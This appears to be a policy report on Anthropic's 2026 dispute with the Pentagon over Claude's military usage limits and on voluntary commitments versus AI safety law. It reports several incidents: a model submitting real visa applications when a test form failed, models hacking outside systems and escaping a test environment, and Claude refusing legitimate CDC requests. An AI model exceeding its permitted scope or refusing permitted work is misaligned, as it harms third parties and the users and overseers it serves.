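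Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. It couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk score that the military version of Claude gave each one, and it couldn't change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic might have learned about it only from the press.

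In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, agencies can buy Americans' location records from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such records into profiles of millions of people.

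Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. The two sides therefore disagreed less about what the military should do than about whether a supplier could write limits into a contract and help interpret them.

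Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand in January 2026, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. Relations worsened after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) cites a senior official who said an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether Claude had been used in the raid. Michael later cited an executive's question about a military operation, apparently this one, as a reason for distrust. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

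### The ultimatum and the blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat treated Anthropic as essential, even though the first treated it as a danger to national security.

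Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not in good conscience agree to the demand. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to their military work. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

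The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo from Michael dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic estimated that the penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the most it could have earned from the two-year contract. A company may be able to afford losing one government customer but not every customer that also works for the military. Smaller developers would find it even harder to refuse the government's terms.

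### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, and challenges to each go to a different court, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) concerns the second law, passed in 2018, which the Pentagon has rarely used.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
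| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August: the government acted unlawfully | 25 September: the exclusion was lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Practical effect | Blocks the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar it from Pentagon work |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects, without first giving it a chance to respond. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it had no such access, and the government did not dispute this. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. But it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it couldn't trust the company.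 Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The Washington judges took the risk from future versions more seriously. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford's *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (2026).

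The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference, because it is easier to show that "any person" might tamper with a product than that "an adversary" might. The Pentagon's fear also has some basis, since training largely determines what a model refuses. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though nobody has shown that Anthropic intended this. But every developer shapes its models through training, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it, so the risk is a weak reason to blacklist a single supplier, though it is a good reason to test every supplier's models thoroughly.

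On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling threatens all defence contractors. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply-chain risk.

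By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Without waiting for the decision, the Pentagon was preparing in September to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

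### Who should decide what the military may do?

The government's best argument is that it is democratically accountable. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off money, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. After an early ruling, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. If every supplier set its own limits, a commander using five models would have to follow five sets of rules, each with its own vague terms.

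Limits can also cause trouble in an emergency. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. Fortune (2026) reports that until recently Claude was the only model authorised for classified settings, so a refusal by Anthropic could have come close to a veto. Michael says the Pentagon's leaders were shocked to learn how much they depended on one supplier.

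Anthropic can reply that a manufacturer should be able to say what its product is not safe for. An aircraft maker sets a maximum load, and nobody regards that as interfering with military command. Anthropic stated its limits before the Pentagon bought the product, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Restricting a government customer to "lawful" uses is a weak limit where the law says little or where officials interpret it in secret. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it is a departmental directive that the department can rewrite without asking Congress. Democracies also normally let private citizens decline work they think is wrong, unless the legislature compels them.

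The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. The right to decide how the military fights does not include a right to every company's labour, or to punish a company for declining. A supplier can refuse a contract, but that does not entitle it to approve individual operations after the sale. The Pentagon could have rejected Anthropic's terms and bought from someone else, as buyers usually do when they can't agree with a supplier.

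This works only if the buyer has an alternative. Replacing a model is slow because staff have to remove each connection separately and the new model has to pass security reviews. An expert told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes "months and months and months". The Pentagon should keep at least two developers' models approved for each essential task. That would cost more, but officials would have less reason to treat a supplier's refusal as a threat.

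### The terms other developers accepted

The Pentagon asked four developers to let it use their AI for "all lawful purposes", according to *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. In February, xAI reportedly agreed to those terms for classified work.

OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic. The passages it published allow use for all lawful purposes and bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added a sentence ruling out intentional use for domestic surveillance of Americans. It runs the models only in the cloud, keeps control of its safety filters and involves staff with security clearances.

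Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April for "any lawful government purpose". According to press accounts, the agreement states that the AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful decisions.

Anthropic's written prohibitions were stricter. OpenAI's weapons clause depends on what policy requires, although OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules in force when it was signed. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". But OpenAI's filters could in principle block a forbidden request, whereas Anthropic had only a promise. Outsiders can't judge how much this difference matters, because OpenAI has not published the full contract or said which military requests its filters block.

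OpenAI's terms also weaken the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Officials said they feared that a supplier could interfere with a model during an operation, yet they signed with OpenAI, which runs its model on the cloud and controls its filters. Some employees of OpenAI and Google evidently saw a common interest with Anthropic, since they filed a brief supporting it in a personal capacity, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

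### Claude in the Iran war

The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after the blacklisting. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reports that Maven relied on prompts and workflows built with Claude. According to a summary by Paige McNamee of Capital Brief, *The Washington Post* reported that Maven suggested and ranked targets in real time and that the military would keep using Claude until it had a replacement. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer confirmed in mid-March that operations in Iran were using Anthropic's products.

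Nobody has reported that Claude fired a weapon. The usual answer to who is responsible for a strike is the human who approved it, but approval means little if that person had no time to check the target. The military struck as many as 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the *Post*'s account in Startmag, an Italian business site. At that rate, a single team working without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each target, and 20 teams would have had about 29 minutes. The number of reviewers is not public, and officers may have checked many of the targets before the war.

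One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published by Newsweek in November, reported that US officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. It is not known whether Claude played any part. The Next Web reported that Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know whether the military had used Claude in that strike.

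Amodei's answer is consistent with the court's finding that Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses its models. The commander who approves a strike is responsible for it. Palantir should be responsible for how its software presents a target, and Anthropic for what it told the buyer about the model's errors. But investigators can't divide the blame without records of which model version produced a recommendation, what information it had, and what the reviewer changed. Contracts should require the military to keep those records.

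### Writing the terms in advance

Amodei's two objections need different remedies. His objection to autonomous weapons is mainly about reliability, so testing could settle it. A contract could exclude a use until the model passes an agreed test under realistic conditions. Government testers would run the test, and the developer could see the results. His objection to mass surveillance would remain even if the model worked perfectly. The parties would have to define "mass surveillance", for example by saying whether it includes analysing data that an agency has bought, or leave the question to Congress.

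A list of uses is clearer than a general phrase such as "all lawful uses". It could have three parts:

- uses the buyer can begin at once, such as translation, maintenance schedules and checking code;
- uses that need safeguards, such as ranking targets for a person to review;
- uses that both sides have to approve in writing first, such as letting a weapon choose its own targets.

Lists go out of date, so the parties should review them whenever the developer supplies a substantially new model. The parties also need a rule for uses that nobody thought of. They could let the buyer go ahead with an unlisted use that resembles a permitted one, provided the buyer tells the developer within a fixed time.

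If nobody can check whether a government customer keeps to the agreed limits, the developer has to rely entirely on trust. The Pentagon can't let a supplier read its classified prompts freely, but an inspector general or an assessor with a security clearance could examine a sample and tell the developer only whether the Pentagon had kept to the terms. This would give Anthropic more assurance than it had in 2025 without giving it any role in operations.

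The parties also need a way to settle disputes without stopping a military operation. A commander who believed lives depended on a use the contract might not allow could proceed, record the reason and report it within, say, 72 hours. A panel with security clearances would then decide whether the use had broken the contract. If it had, the developer could end the agreement after a transition period long enough to install a replacement. The government would promise not to designate the developer a supply-chain risk over a contract dispute unless it had separate evidence of sabotage.

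Ordinary federal contracts have a disputes process and usually require the supplier to keep working while a dispute is being resolved. But Anthropic's 2025 deal was an "other transaction agreement", a flexible arrangement that falls outside most procurement rules. Agencies like these agreements because they are quick to sign, but the parties have to write their own disputes clause, and they should do so before they disagree.

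Only legislation can set the same limits for every supplier. If Congress prohibited a use, the military could not get around the prohibition by changing suppliers, and no company would lose business by refusing. If Congress expressly allowed a use after a public debate, a developer could still decline, but it would have a weaker case for saying the law had failed to keep up. Congress could also require notice and independent evidence before the government designates an American company as a supply-chain risk. Legislation is slow, so contracts will have to set the limits for now.

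### Military exemptions in civilian AI law

Most civilian AI laws exempt military use. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. California's SB 53 excludes the lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Such exemptions make sense because a civilian regulator may lack the clearances to inspect a weapon, and publishing a safety report could help an enemy.

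Constantin (2026) argues in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the American fight could not happen in the same way in Europe. Even so, the AI Act would not determine which military uses a European defence ministry and its supplier should allow. They would have to settle that by contract or under other laws, as in the United States.

The exemptions are hard to contain because the same model can serve both civilian and military customers. Under the AI Act, a developer that sells a system to hospitals and to the army still has to comply with the civilian rules. If the police borrow a military surveillance system, the Act applies to that use. But a regulator can enforce this only if it knows about the loan, and the people who know may be bound by secrecy. Governments can also stretch "national security" to include border control or the monitoring of protesters.

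Military versions can endanger civilians as well. They may refuse fewer requests than the public version, so a thief or a dishonest contractor would get a more dangerous tool. California's exemption also means that a developer might not have to tell the state about a model error that contributed to many deaths in a lawful military operation, even though a hospital or power company might be relying on a model with the same flaw.

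Lawmakers could narrow these gaps by exempting military uses rather than whole models. A developer would still have to protect a military version from theft and report serious flaws that the version shares with civilian products. Reports containing secrets could go to officials with clearances, who would pass on only what civilian users need to protect themselves.

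## Choosing between voluntary commitments and law

A contract sets limits for one developer and one customer. To set rules for a whole industry, a government can pass a law or ask developers for voluntary commitments, which are public promises they aren't legally required to keep. The US federal government has relied mostly on voluntary commitments since 2023, while California, New York and the EU have passed laws.

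### What each form offers

Governments can secure voluntary commitments faster than they can pass and enforce laws. Six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026 the week after the idea came up at a state dinner, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the act takes effect only in January 2027. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. By the time a law applies, the models its drafters had in mind may be several generations old.

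Developers may also be more candid when they don't fear a penalty. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. A company facing a fine for each application might have consulted its lawyers first. But a developer that chooses what to disclose can also withhold its worst incidents.

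*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes other advantages of voluntary measures. Companies can try different ways of meeting the same goal, follow one set of promises in countries with different legal systems, and concentrate on the goal instead of on reducing their legal risk. But a company can sign and then do little, and its signature may make the public think somebody has dealt with the problem.

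A law binds every company that meets its definition, including those that would never have made a voluntary commitment. It also stays in force when a company changes its mind, as Google did in 2025 when it dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a promise to stop training stronger models if it lacked adequate safeguards, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little while its rivals carried on.

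The earlier example of two firms shows why voluntary promises are fragile. Each firm was better off by 3 without the safeguard, whatever its rival did. If both promise to adopt it, each can still gain 3 by secretly breaking its promise, so a firm will keep its promise only if it expects to lose more than 3 by breaking it. If outsiders would notice three breaches in four, a loss of just over 4 in fines or lost customers is enough. If they would notice only one in ten, the loss has to be more than 30. A law can help by raising the penalty and by letting inspectors look for breaches, but a law with high fines and no inspectors may achieve less than a voluntary promise that anyone can check.

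### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

The Biden White House obtained eight commitments from seven companies in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have people try to make their models misbehave before release, to share information about dangers, to protect unreleased model weights and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The commitments were separate from President Biden's executive order on AI, so they remained in place when President Trump revoked it.

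Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple did worst with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with about 40% for the other ten companies. The forum may have helped its members comply, but they are also the companies with the most money and the most to lose from an accident.

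The lowest score was 17%, for protecting model weights. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the individual companies' scores average about 17%.) Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme for insider threats. The second-lowest score was 34%, for rewarding people who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned points for sharing information with the government, through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

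These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and a company that describes its security in detail may help a thief. Some companies that scored zero may therefore have good security. But for each question about weight security, at least one company gave a satisfactory public answer, so the others could probably have said more without much risk. The highest average score, 92% for marking AI-generated sound and images, is inflated because half of the companies made no models that generate them and passed automatically.

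The study also can't show whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. All 16 reported on their models' abilities, for example, but companies have good commercial reasons to do that anyway. The most useful finding is that 17 months after the first companies signed, outsiders still could not tell whether most of them had done what they promised about security, and the White House had set up no way to check.

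The wording of the commitments made compliance harder to check. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, so a company slightly behind the leaders could argue that it had promised nothing. The September version removed that argument by comparing each new model with the company's own best one. But some promises were still very vague, such as the commitment to "generally" protect children. Meta scored a point for working with child-safety groups even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

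### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip company Nvidia. The text fits on one page. Mascellino describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

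1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems unintentionally.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
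4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The accord contains no penalties and no timetable. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch but did not sign, although both had signed the 2023 commitments. Their missing signatures matter because they run two of the largest cloud services, where many other companies use AI models, and can see misuse that a model's developer cannot. Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, also attended but did not sign.

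The accord includes an outside check, which is an important improvement on the 2023 commitments. It also addresses a weakness inside companies, where executives can ignore safety warnings. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard such warnings directly could have made them harder to ignore.

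But the auditors report to the board, so the public and the government may never learn what they find. The board committee may also not be very independent, since at Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace the directors. And because there is no deadline, a company without an outside auditor can't yet be accused of breaking its promise. Each signatory could fix much of this without a law by publishing a short statement that names its auditor and committee members.

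The signatories disagree about what comes next. The accord mentions that turning its measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, took it as evidence that the companies were already accepting responsibility. Anyone who thinks a law is unnecessary has reason to want the accord to work well, because another hacking incident at a signatory would be the best argument against relying on it.

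### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

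On 15 October, the task force adopted its 120-day charter and asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, lead a working group on the accord.

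The task force has so far produced demands and plans but no rules. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and quickly repair any harm. The day after the task force first met, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. As of 30 November, companies still decided how, when and what to report after a model broke out of its test environment, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

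The word "must" here does not refer to any published federal rule requiring the disclosure, but the officials who asked for it have other powers. Michael's department buys AI and has blacklisted one developer. The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June. A developer that receives a firm request from this government will probably comply, as Anthropic seems to have done when the White House asked it to delay British testing.

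This kind of pressure is fast and can be effective, but companies are less candid than they would be under a truly voluntary commitment, because they fear what officials might do. They also lack the protections of law, such as published rules, equal treatment and a court that can overturn mistakes.

### Binding laws and their penalties

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, protect unreleased model weights and respond to incidents. The law also covers transparency reports, incidents and whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act is similar. In the EU, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep their models secure.

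| | In force | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher |

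For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation is about $1 million. State fines this small can't deter a large developer by themselves, although a lawsuit by a state attorney general can also bring embarrassing documents and bad publicity. The European Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market.

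Illinois legislators have worked on a third state law, SB 315, which would add independent verification of key disclosures to the model set by California and New York (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). The Institute for Security and Technology listed it among "recent and pending" laws in June. Lehane wrote in July that Illinois had "advanced" the legislation, which could mean the bill was still awaiting the governor's signature, so it is safer not to count it among the laws in force.

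Independent verification would matter a lot. California lets developers describe their own security and relies on whistleblowers, journalists and the attorney general to find out whether the descriptions are true. The 2023 commitments had the same problem.

Enforcement has barely begun, and no fine on a frontier developer under any of these laws seems to be public. The first well-known dispute came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cyber risk, and the group said the company had released it without safeguards that its own framework required for such a model. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and admitted that its wording was ambiguous. Such ambiguity can make it hard to prove that a company has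 violated a rule it wrote itself.

### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act describes developers' duties in general terms, and the EU's code of practice explains one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission can take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. A developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties, but must convince the Commission that its own methods are good enough.

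In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code backed by the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. A year later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted a voluntary accord with no law behind it.

The arrangement combines some strengths of voluntary commitments and law. Experts can update a code faster than a parliament can amend an act, and a company can't escape its duties by refusing to sign the code. Its success depends on whether the Commission checks the companies that follow their own methods, and checking them will be difficult with a team of 36.

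### OpenAI's blueprint and its rivals' positions

OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026. Apart from testing before release, it has four main elements:

- **Audits.** Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow the law and their own safety framework.
- **Liability.** Developers would remain responsible for severe harms, with no "blanket safe harbors".
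- **Weight security.** Developers would have to protect unreleased weights against hackers and dishonest employees.
- **Preemption.** The federal law would replace state laws on the same frontier risks. States could still regulate other matters, such as the protection of children.

OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism" because states would work out the rules first and Congress would then adopt them nationally. The security requirement is a good choice, since the security of model weights was the area where companies showed the least evidence of keeping their promises in 2023.

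The Institute for Security and Technology points out that an auditor would check whether a developer followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete. The developer could also remove anything it considered a trade secret or a security risk. The institute suggests that developers file a full version with a regulator in confidence, so that the regulator can judge the omissions. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. CAISSI could reduce this problem by assigning auditors from an approved list.

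The liability section contains a single principle, and "severe risk", a term on which several of the duties depend, has no definition. The institute compares this omission with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. As recently as April 2026, OpenAI supported another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability for certain catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed that bill.

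Anthropic wants a stricter law. It endorsed SB 53 before California passed it, and it wants the federal government to have the power to block releases. Amodei still signed the September accord. These positions are consistent because a company can accept a weak promise while campaigning for a stronger law. However, opponents of the law can then cite the promise as a reason to wait.

Meta has mostly preferred voluntary commitments. An accord like the one Zuckerberg drafted leaves Meta in charge of its own controls, and the company can abandon it without legal consequences. OpenAI takes a position between voluntary commitments and law. It wants binding duties but would let the developer decide whether to release a model.

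### Should federal law replace state laws?

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject. Congress can set a minimum standard that states may exceed, or a single national standard that they may not exceed. OpenAI wants a single national standard for frontier safety, as do many developers and investors who want lighter rules.

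Lehane argues that states can't do the most important work because they have no access to classified information and would in effect be making national security decisions for the whole country. On this view, different state laws would also use up money that small companies could spend on safety. These are strong arguments against fifty separate testing systems, but much weaker ones against state rules on publishing safety plans or protecting whistleblowers, which don't require classified information. California's and New York's laws are also similar enough that a developer can meet most of both with the same documents.

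Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has had years to act and has not. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of broadband funds. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

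Several federal proposals followed. The White House (2026) published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which was still a proposal in July. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Lehane called many of its provisions thoughtful and worthy of support. Trahan also co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act on civilian oversight. None had created binding federal duties by late November, and developers were still deciding for themselves what to report.

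The order in which Congress acts matters as much as what the law says. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that if a federal law cancels state laws immediately, developers will face no working rules until CAISSI has developed its tests and found auditors. If the federal system takes 18 months to build and developers release 36 frontier models a year, as in the earlier estimate, they would release 54 models during that time.

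Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty is ready. The federal rule on publishing safety frameworks could replace California's almost immediately, because developers already write them. State incident reporting could end once a federal office can receive the reports. OpenAI would still get its single national standard, though later, and would have a reason to help CAISSI prepare quickly.

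Congress would also have to define the "same frontier safety risks" on which states could no longer legislate. A chatbot that helps a teenager buy a weapon could fall under either child protection or public safety, and companies would ask courts to decide. Congress could limit such disputes by listing the state duties that the federal law replaces instead of describing a subject area. It could also let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, as it did in the law on children's online privacy. That would preserve a single standard without depending on one small federal agency to enforce it.

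### A promise that becomes enforceable

SB 53 makes a large developer's own safety framework legally binding. The developer decides what goes into the framework, within limits, but the state can fine it for breaking the framework or for making seriously misleading statements about it. This suits a field where nobody yet knows the best safeguards, because developers can choose their methods but must then use them.

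The danger is that companies will promise less. A lawyer may replace a clear promise to delay a dangerous model with a promise to "consider appropriate measures". A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Lawmakers can limit this by requiring companies to give specific answers to a few questions, such as which test result would make them delay a release.

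Consumer law can have a similar effect. The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it has often done so when a company broke its published privacy policy. A first case usually ends in an order, and the company faces fines if it violates that order. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, paid $5 billion for such a violation. The FTC, whose chair helps lead the task force, could try the same with the September accord. It would probably struggle, because the accord makes few specific claims and few customers relied on it.

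Investors may also be able to enforce some promises, because they can sue a listed company over misleading statements, including exaggerated claims about its safeguards. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, and warned in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But shareholder lawsuits compensate investors for a fall in the share price, not victims of a cyberattack for their losses.

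### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets certain conditions. The task force has urged federal agencies to limit regulatory penalties for AI companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on the website of the software company Emergent. American pilots have similar protection when they report honest mistakes.

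A broader safe harbour would protect any developer that adopts approved safeguards from liability to victims, but it may achieve less than its supporters hope. In the two-firm example, suppose a firm that adopts the safeguard pays nothing if a misuse event occurs, while a firm without it still loses 50. If the rival has not adopted the safeguard, a firm loses 7 by adopting it and 10 by refusing, so it adopts. But if the rival has adopted it, the firm loses 3 by adopting and only 2 by refusing, because refusing wins it customers from the rival. Only one firm therefore adopts the safeguard, even though adopting it brings complete immunity.

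The chance of an event is then 12%, and the public's expected loss is 60. A law requiring both firms to adopt the safeguard would reduce that loss to 20. Immunity also leaves victims without compensation and gives the protected firm no financial reason to exceed the approved minimum. OpenAI's blueprint rightly rejects blanket protection.

### Conditions on government purchases

A government can also refuse to buy from developers that don't meet its standards. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies ban frontier systems from government computers unless they have undergone a recognised safety evaluation. The proposal would also bar agencies from buying products that rely on unevaluated frontier models for sensitive work. The evaluation would cover the whole system as the agency uses it, including its safeguards, because the same model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another.

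The government can require testing for the AI models it uses sooner than it can pass a general law, and private customers such as banks may copy the requirement. It could also cover Chinese open-weight models, whose developers ignore American voluntary commitments, by keeping them out of federal systems until someone has tested them. But the requirement has no effect on a developer that doesn't want government customers, or on a criminal who downloads a model. Many of the tests it depends on also don't exist yet.

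Governments can easily abuse their purchasing power, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. Agencies should publish their purchasing conditions in advance, apply them to every supplier and limit them to safety and security. They should tell a supplier that fails to meet the conditions why it failed and let it try again.

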